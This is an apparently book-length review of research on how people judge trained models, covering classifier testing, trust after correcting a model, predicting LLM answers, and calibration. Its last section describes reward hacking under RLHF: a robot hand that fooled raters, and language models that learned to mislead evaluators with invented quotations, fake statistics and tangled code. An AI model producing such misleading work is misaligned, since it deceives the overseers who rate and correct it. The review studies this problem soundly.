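Hong and colleagues asked people what they would do differently next time, and 22 said they would change nothing. Their classifiers had an average F1 score of 98% on their own test photographs. Even a perfect result on 15 photographs would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that is wrong 18% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting 15 randomly chosen photographs right. Five nearly identical photographs of a jar test little more than one would. These 22 people may still have had good classifiers, but everyone chose different objects, so Hong and colleagues could not compare the classifiers on a common test.

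Most people had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. The average F1 score was 75%, which implies that the other 78 people averaged about 68%. Yet the second attempt was no better than the first, and 19 people said they had no idea what to change. Fewer people varied the background the second time. Hong and colleagues suspect participants were trying to make their training photographs more like their test photographs, which can raise their own test scores without making the classifier work in more places. The participants were also paid workers with no plans to use the classifier, so they had less reason to be thorough than the cellist did.

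### Letting the program suggest what to check

Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, tried to help people find a classifier's mistakes by suggesting which of its answers to check. The title refers to cases where only the user knows the right answer, such as which folder an email belongs in. They proposed three ways to choose the answers:

- **Least confidence.** The person first checks the items for which the classifier gives its own answer the lowest probability.
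- **Least similarity.** The person first checks the items that are least like the training examples, judging by the words they contain.
- **Fewest key words.** The program lists the 20 words that are most useful for telling the categories apart, and the person first checks the items that contain the fewest of them.

The researchers first simulated the checking on messages and news stories with known labels. One classifier was wrong about only 3.5% of news stories, so checking ten answers at random would have about a 30% chance of revealing at least one mistake. But 63% of the answers picked for low confidence were wrong, so checking ten of them would reveal about six mistakes.

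They also simulated two strategies that people might find intuitive, which were checking a typical example of each category and checking items with many of the key words. These usually did no better than random checks and sometimes did worse, because even a poor classifier tends to get such items right. In Hong and colleagues' study, 98 of the 100 participants chose easy cases of this kind by including an object's logo or label in their test photographs.

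Groce and colleagues then gave 48 people, none of them computer science students, ten minutes with each version of the program. Every version showed 200 messages that a classifier had sorted into four topics, with 30 mistakes. People found an average of 6.5 mistakes without suggestions, 12.2 with the least-confidence method, 10.3 with least similarity and 10.0 with fewest key words.

Part of the improvement may have come from another feature, since only the versions with suggestions also marked similar messages as right or wrong after each check. This extended people's checks to 117 of the 200 messages on average. When the program marked an answer as right, it was correct 92% of the time, so people could safely skip most of those messages. Its "wrong" marks were correct only 19% of the time, but there were few of them.

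The least-confidence method will not suggest messages that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. One message asked about the Mission Aviation Fellowship and belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently filed it under computers. Only 9 of 24 people found this mistake with the least-confidence method. With the key-word method, 19 of 23 found it, because the message contained none of the key words.

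Checking the items a classifier is least confident about finds more mistakes, but it doesn't measure overall accuracy. Someone who made ten of these checks on the news classifier and saw six mistakes might conclude it was useless, even though it was right 96.5% of the time. A person who also wants to know the overall success rate needs a random sample, as with the robot arm tested at the corners of its workspace.

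Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the tests before training. Their proposed tool would ask people to pick examples that the model must get right, warn them if the selection was lopsided, and show the model's answer to each example after training. This would stop people from choosing tests to suit a model they already like, although they could still leave out the cases that matter.

### People who correct a model think less of it

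The evidence so far suggests that people are too easily satisfied with classifiers they have trained. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that giving feedback can instead reduce people's trust in a system. In the study, 153 people saw three rounds of 30 images with boxes that a computer had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes themselves and put mistakes in 18 of the 90 images.

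Everyone judged whether the system had got each image right or wrong. About half of them also corrected its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and were told that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The corrections had no effect on the system's accuracy, which over the three rounds rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

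After each round, people estimated the system's accuracy. Those who corrected it gave lower estimates than those who only watched for mistakes, and at the end they trusted it less. This was true whether the system got better, got worse or stayed the same. But when its accuracy rose, both groups said that it had improved.

The effect on the estimates was small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation. Correcting the system made people's opinion of it less favourable, but the experiment does not show that their judgement became less accurate. Lower estimates would be an improvement if people would otherwise have been too generous.

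Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. A person can quickly approve an image the system got right but has to stop and work on one it got wrong. Irritation could also contribute, since the people who made corrections had more to do and had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly learned.

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) found a more complicated pattern in two experiments, with 178 and 180 people. In both, a classifier labeled emails as being about hockey or baseball. The classifier was weak in one experiment and strong in the other. Some people gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label of every email, and others named the three words in each email that should have decided its label. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words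 that had most influenced the classifier.

No participant saw the classifier change during the experiment. Those who gave feedback knew it would take effect only after they had reviewed all 20 emails. The researchers applied the feedback afterwards to see how much it helped.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a large test set | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Mistakes among the 20 emails people saw | 5 | 2 |
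| Average rating of its accuracy (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Effect of correcting labels on that rating | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Effect of naming words on that rating | Lower | No clear effect |
| Effect of feedback on trust | Higher | Depended on explanations |
| Accuracy after applying corrected labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy after applying named words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

With the weak classifier, people who named words trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but rated its accuracy lower. This may be because the two questions concerned different times. People could judge its accuracy at telling hockey from baseball from the emails they had just seen. The trust question was about whether they would rely on it to sort their boss's emails, which would happen after it had learned from their feedback. They may have expected it to improve, and naming words did raise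 its accuracy by almost 10 points.

Explanations lowered trust in the weak classifier, probably because they showed that it relied on odd words. They had no clear effect on people's ratings of its accuracy. With the strong classifier, people who named words but saw no explanation trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation.

Like the Nao teachers' ratings, the accuracy ratings don't show whether people overestimated either classifier. But Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked people to predict how the weak classifier would now label an email it had previously mislabeled. Among the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would get the email right. They were wrong, because the classifier had received no new information and would give the same answer again. Some said it would learn from its mistakes, and only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to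 learn from. A person who believes that a model corrects itself may deploy a faulty one and expect the faults to disappear.

### Why building and correcting may have different effects

People who build a model seem very satisfied with it, while people who correct one become more critical, and this may be because they pay attention to different things. Builders watch the score rise and the model gain new abilities, whereas correctors have to act on every mistake but can pass quickly over the right answers. Something similar might have happened with the Simon robot, whose teachers underestimated it when it kept asking questions.

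The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Honeycutt and colleagues' results fit it, and so does the consultants' impression that clients trust a model more if they help to build it. But in Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, correcting labels had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the classifier was, even though this kind of feedback should draw the most attention to mistakes. Naming words did lower the ratings of the weak classifier, but people had to name three words for every email, even those the classifier got right.

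Who chooses the test examples may matter more. Honeycutt and colleagues made sure every participant in their study saw 18 mistakes. People who train their own classifiers usually choose their own tests, and those who choose easy ones may see no mistakes. They could then be too optimistic even if building a model had no effect on their attention.

Builders can also keep correcting a classifier until they stop seeing mistakes. The cellist rated some early versions of her classifiers poorly, but she spent much of her time correcting them and finished with versions that she rated 9 or 10. The people who corrected the face detector couldn't reach that point, because it kept making mistakes whatever they did.

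None of these studies compared people who built a model with people who corrected the same model. A direct test would have some people build a classifier, others correct it, and the rest only watch. All would then see the same random sample of its answers and estimate the percentage it gets right. If the builders still gave higher estimates than the others, their optimism could not come from having chosen easier tests.

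## Predicting a language model's other answers from a few

A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so people can't test it on everything it does, as they might with a classifier that does one job. They try a few questions and guess how it will answer the rest. They may guess wrong if they assume that a machine with one ability can do whatever else a person with that ability could do. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the Khepera robot's teachers had made a similar assumption.

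In the main studies of this assumption, participants judged models they had not trained. This helps to isolate the cause, because pride in their own teaching could not affect their judgement. But the studies don't measure how wrong teachers are, because a teacher knows some of what the model has been taught and can keep testing it, while most of these participants saw only the answers the researchers showed them.

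### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about its answer to another. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard tests for language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

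For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. An answer about a sitcom, for example, tells people little about the model's arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to choose better pairs for the survey. In a final test on 492 pairs, BERT could tell a pair that changed people's estimates from one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% when using only whether the first answer was right. People's inferences are evidently regular enough to predict from the wording of the questions.

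People's predictions can also be wrong. Llama 2, a model from 2023, worked out which position a footballer was playing after three players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a similar puzzle about the same players, but it failed. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy and then could not say whether stabbing someone was clearly wrong.

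### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably assume that it can do all three.

Suppose there is one question of each kind, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses α points. The first model's user asks it only the arithmetic question and gains 1 point. The second model's user asks all three and gains 2 − α. If α is greater than 1, the second user does worse, even though the second model can do everything the first can and more.

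To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues used a score that rewards belief in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong:

score = (total belief in right answers + α × total doubt about wrong answers) / (number right + α × number wrong)

Belief runs from 0 to 1, and doubt is 1 minus belief. A user who weighs benefits and harms in this way should use the model only when their belief is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

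Suppose a user is 60% sure that the second imaginary model can answer an arithmetic question, and equally sure that it can answer a single-variable calculus question. After seeing it solve the multivariable problem, the user is 90% sure of both. The model then gets the arithmetic question right and the single-variable question wrong.

| | 60% sure of both | 90% sure of both |
|---|---|---|
| Score when α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
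| Score when α = 99 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The extra confidence helps on one question as much as it hurts on the other when the penalty for errors is small, but it lowers the score by almost three quarters when the penalty is large.

Vafa and colleagues calculated this score for eight models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569). At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 had the lowest (0.379), and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest (0.392).

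This reversal reflects a small difference between the models. At the 99% threshold, a model's score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt, on average, the answers it got wrong. The published figures imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 63% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The published table has no margins of error. At those levels of belief, a user who insisted on 99% certainty would rarely rely on either model. With a different scoring formula, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at the 95% threshold.

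Part of the reversal is probably also due to GPT-4 being right more often. A better model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's expectations for its answers to related questions, including the ones it will get wrong. The same would happen with a very knowledgeable person whose few mistakes were hard to foresee. The scores are for models from 2023 and earlier, but this mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age.

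### Whether people judge other people better

If people misjudge language models because they expect machines to be like people, they should make better predictions about other people's answers. Vafa and colleagues tested this with school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. The comparison covers only two subjects, and the human answers came from 15 people.

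Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people wrongly expected ChatGPT to do worse on school mathematics problems that humans find harder. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of the 414 problems right, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen person would solve it by 6.5 points, and their estimate for ChatGPT by 3.2 points. They allowed for the difference between ChatGPT and people, but only by about half as much as they should have.

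In a second experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw each result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Since the AI performed equally well in both versions, its humanlike presentation probably caused some of the mistaken choices.

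The same assumption can make people underestimate a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after seeing the more human ones.

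Not every experiment finds this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams. Some saw it make mistakes on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex ones. The first group then bid an average of 23 cents to use the tool and the second group 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so even the complex ones may not have seemed very hard.

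People also carry expectations from one kind of task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable, since good performance at one task often indicates a good system. But it becomes a problem when people are slow to correct it, and participants revised their estimates on average about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule.

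That average combines two very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the reported estimates did not change at all after feedback. When people did change their estimates, it was by about the recommended amount. Some people may have revised their opinion slightly without bothering to move the slider, so the unchanged answers don't prove that people learned nothing.

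Newer models have this problem too. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested people and language models on a made-up verb. People readily used it in new kinds of sentences even when they had no meaning for it, while the models did consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones.

### The model's confidence and the user's

People can also judge a language model's answers by the explanations it gives. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from an explanation how likely an answer is to be right. It used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, for multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia.

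The researchers first measured each model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

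Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The "matched" rows come from a second experiment, described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 10 points | 15 points | 14 points |
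| Calibration error, users | 26 points | 29 points | 17 points |
| Calibration error, users, matched wording | 15 points | 23 points | 11 points |
| Discrimination, model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination, users | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Discrimination, users, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

The models' internal probabilities thus contained useful information that did not reach the users. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the users' calibration error came from overestimating the models. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

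Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a user who knew roughly how accurate it usually was would have overestimated its score in the experiment. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about equally well on the full set of questions (51%) and the selected ones (50%). It also doesn't explain why users had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

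People still have trouble telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Right answers got an average rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Given the spread of the ratings, that difference corresponds to a discrimination of roughly 55%.

### Longer explanations

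In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version was a single sentence of about nine words that gave the answer and the model's level of confidence.

People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. They suspect that training on human preferences encourages models to write long explanations.

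Length may matter less when the difference is small. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no relation between the length of a chatbot's answers and how much people's confidence changed. But the chatbot's personalised answers were only 21 words longer than the others, and they also differed in other ways.

What an explanation argues for may also matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong. The last column of the table is the false positive rate, calculated from the published results.

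| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the model's reasoning judged the same share of answers correctly (60%) as people who read both sides. The main difference was that they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Each group had only 25 people judging eight answers each, so even the improvement over seeing no explanation (54%) could be due to chance. Still, if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, arguments on both sides look like the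 better choice.

### Matching the words to the confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, users' calibration error was smaller and their discrimination better (see the "matched" rows in the table).

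This simulated a model that expresses its confidence honestly, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give good results on the same data. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 65% across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 59% with ordinary explanations. Better estimates did not lead to better answers when participants then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one.

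The remedy also needs a model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are, on average, more confident than accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. An overconfident model can make its users overconfident too. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answers became about 6 percentage points more accurate and 11 points more confident in their own answers. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, the gains were 7.5 and 16 points.

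Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, combined the two lines of research by asking people to predict GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no follow-up question from its answer to the original question. People predicted more accurately when they also read the model's explanation of its first answer, though how much it helped depended strongly on how the follow-up differed from the original. A model's explanation may therefore help people predict its next answer, even if it does little to help them judge whether an answer is right.

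## Evaluators whose approval trains a language model

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched short videos of its attempts and said which ones looked better. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's viewpoint. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

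In most of the earlier cases, a teacher who misjudged the learner might stop teaching too soon or rely on a bad model, but the misjudgement was not used to train the learner. The robot hand was an exception, because the people watching it rewarded the behaviour that fooled them. Developers train language models on people's approval in much the same way.

### How the training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method behind the robot hand. It has four steps, which run over and over:

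1. The learner acts, and the system picks out pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip in a pair is better, or that they are equally good.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the learner so that its behaviour gets higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each clip a score and converts the two scores into a predicted choice:

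P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip one point ahead has a 73% chance, and a clip three points ahead has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

The contractors spent only three to five seconds on a typical pair. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random. That works for random mistakes, but not for a camera angle that misleads everyone in the same way. The reward model then learns to score a hand in front of an object highly, and more comparisons from the same angle reinforce the error.

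The reward model scores nearly all of the learner's behaviour in place of a person. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. Using a reward model saves people a lot of work, but it also gives the learner many chances to find behaviour that scores well for reasons nobody has checked.

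For a language model, raters judge written answers instead of clips. Suppose a model that can't work out the right answer to a question could either give a wrong answer hesitantly, which raters approve 30% of the time, or give it confidently with an invented statistic, which they approve 60% of the time. A reward for correctness would be the same for both, but a reward for approval would be twice as high on average for the invented statistic. Training on approval will therefore tend to make the model's wrong answers more convincing, although nobody intended this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this argument to AI systems that do research. Training on human feedback optimises their work to appear correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that reviewers miss.

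### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model that had learned to score well on an automatic stand-in for human ratings would also mislead people. They distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what the developer wants. The human rating is the verdict of an evaluator, who usually has limited time. The training reward is the automatic stand-in, which developers need because reinforcement learning takes far more verdicts than people can give. They trained the models only on the training reward.

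In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage with two possible answers, chose one and wrote an argument for it. The right answer was the one that several people had settled on without a time limit. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on such arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, which imitated the preferences of ordinary users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.

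In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the language model was instead rewarded when its program passed the two simplest supplied tests. This choice was based on a pilot study in which evaluators typically checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

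Both tasks used models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small even then. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

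| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who got worse | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up being right less than half the time, perhaps partly because "unsure" counted as a rejection even when the answer was correct.

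These figures also show where the extra approval went. A wrong output that an evaluator approves adds to both approval and errors. A right output adds to correctness and also to either approval or errors, depending on the verdict. It follows that

share of outputs both wrong and approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and the evaluators' error rate by 7.4. Correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. The share of outputs that were wrong but approved therefore rose by 9.3 points, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers.

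### What approval is worth afterwards

A developer who keeps only approved outputs will want to know how many of them are wrong. If *w* is the share of all outputs that are wrong, *f* the false positive rate and *t* the share of right outputs that evaluators approve, then

share of approved outputs that are wrong = *w* × *f* / (*w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *t*)

If half the outputs are wrong, which is about right for the reading task, and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones both before and after training, they approve 35 of the 50 correct outputs in every 100. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates in the table only for questions that both versions of the model got wrong. If those rates apply to every wrong output, evaluators also approve 20 or 21 wrong ones at a rate of 41.0%, so 37% of the approved outputs are wrong. At 65.1%, they approve about 33 wrong ones, and the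 share rises to 48%.

If the model were right 90% of the time, the same change would raise the share from 6% to 9%. But the false positive rate may depend on how common errors are. In most of the experiment's sample, half the outputs were wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data miss a larger share of their targets when those targets are rarer. Evaluators of a very accurate model may therefore let through a larger share of its mistakes.

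### The errors that evaluators missed

On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version did it better. When asked how changes in funding would affect open-access journals, the trained version supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. At other times it picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical gaps were harder to see.

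Training changed the model's programs so that the evaluators' usual checks missed their errors. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the supplied tests, and its structure was clear enough for the evaluator to notice a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 33%. Its logic was so tangled that the evaluator gave up on reading it and wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all three. Wrong programs from the trained model generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

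The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How far the result can be trusted

Each reading passage was about 5,000 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words) and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to search for the relevant lines or rely on the model's argument. The false positive rates on reading therefore come from hurried checking. They are still relevant because much of the feedback developers use comes from people who spend a minute or so on each comparison.

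The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. The model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and the people who then evaluated its programs mostly wrote simple tests too. But the two tests were a realistic stand-in for human evaluators. Their verdicts correlated at .59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the .63 between one evaluator and another, and the trained model's programs also passed tests the evaluators had written themselves.

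The bonus scheme makes the evaluators' stated confidence almost useless. For each program, they earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence they earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. Claiming certainty therefore paid best on average whatever the evaluator believed. Even someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 that way. Wen and colleagues chose the scheme to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the answers as probabilities. Encouraging evaluators to give a verdict may have raised the false positive rate, but the scheme was the same before and after training, so it can't easily explain why the rate rose after training.

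The most informative check was a further round of training that rewarded the models only for correct answers. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Few developers could use this remedy directly, because it requires already knowing the correct answers.

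Results from models of this size also don't show what a more capable model would do. It could earn approval honestly more often, because it would find more right answers, but it could also argue more convincingly for wrong ones.

### A critique and a partial replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) originally intended to build on the experiment. When they reran the reading task with the general reward, the trained model almost always answered A in some runs and B in others. They then looked for the cause in the published code.

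The code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward models received none of the story. The model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models lacked the information to check its answers, so training could improve little except how persuasively the model argued. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged denser programs, which are harder to read.

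They repeated the reading experiment, but gave both models the whole story, used a newer language model (Llama 3.1) and added instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. To see which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but withheld part of the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So accuracy needed the full story to improve, while its original decline also depended on the older model or its instructions.

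Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because raters with little time can't check a long text and a reward model without the text imitates them. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short, that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, and that they had never rewarded or requested deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. They also point out that in the earlier study from which Wen and colleagues took the idea, judges got other help in place of the full story.

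Imitating hurried raters is a reasonable aim, but this reward model had less information than the people it stood in for, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read the passage and look things up. The reading results are best taken as showing how training for approval affects a model that has hardly any honest way to earn it. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading.

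Chandna and colleagues recruited no evaluators, so the human side of the experiment remains untested. They also did not retrain the programming model or use the task-specific reward. Their corrected model could be right more often and still make its remaining errors more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, and evaluators approve 70% of right answers throughout. The share of approved answers that are wrong would then fall from 41% to 28%. Approval would be a better sign of a right answer, even though evaluators would catch a smaller share of the wrong ones.

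Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems, though from the feedback of users rather than hired raters. There is other evidence for this incentive. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters in a widely used data set tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a further round of RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

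### How often raters are right

A model can learn from approval given by mistake, so the accuracy of ordinary raters matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 online workers check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters agreed with the verdicts of more careful human checkers 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%.

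The raters were still useful where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters were right 71.3% of the time. When the raters judged those sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%.

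Majority voting removes mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but not those that most raters share. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a language model can easily increase.

Many ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person chose a sensible account of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", but after the swap praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, for being specific and accurate.

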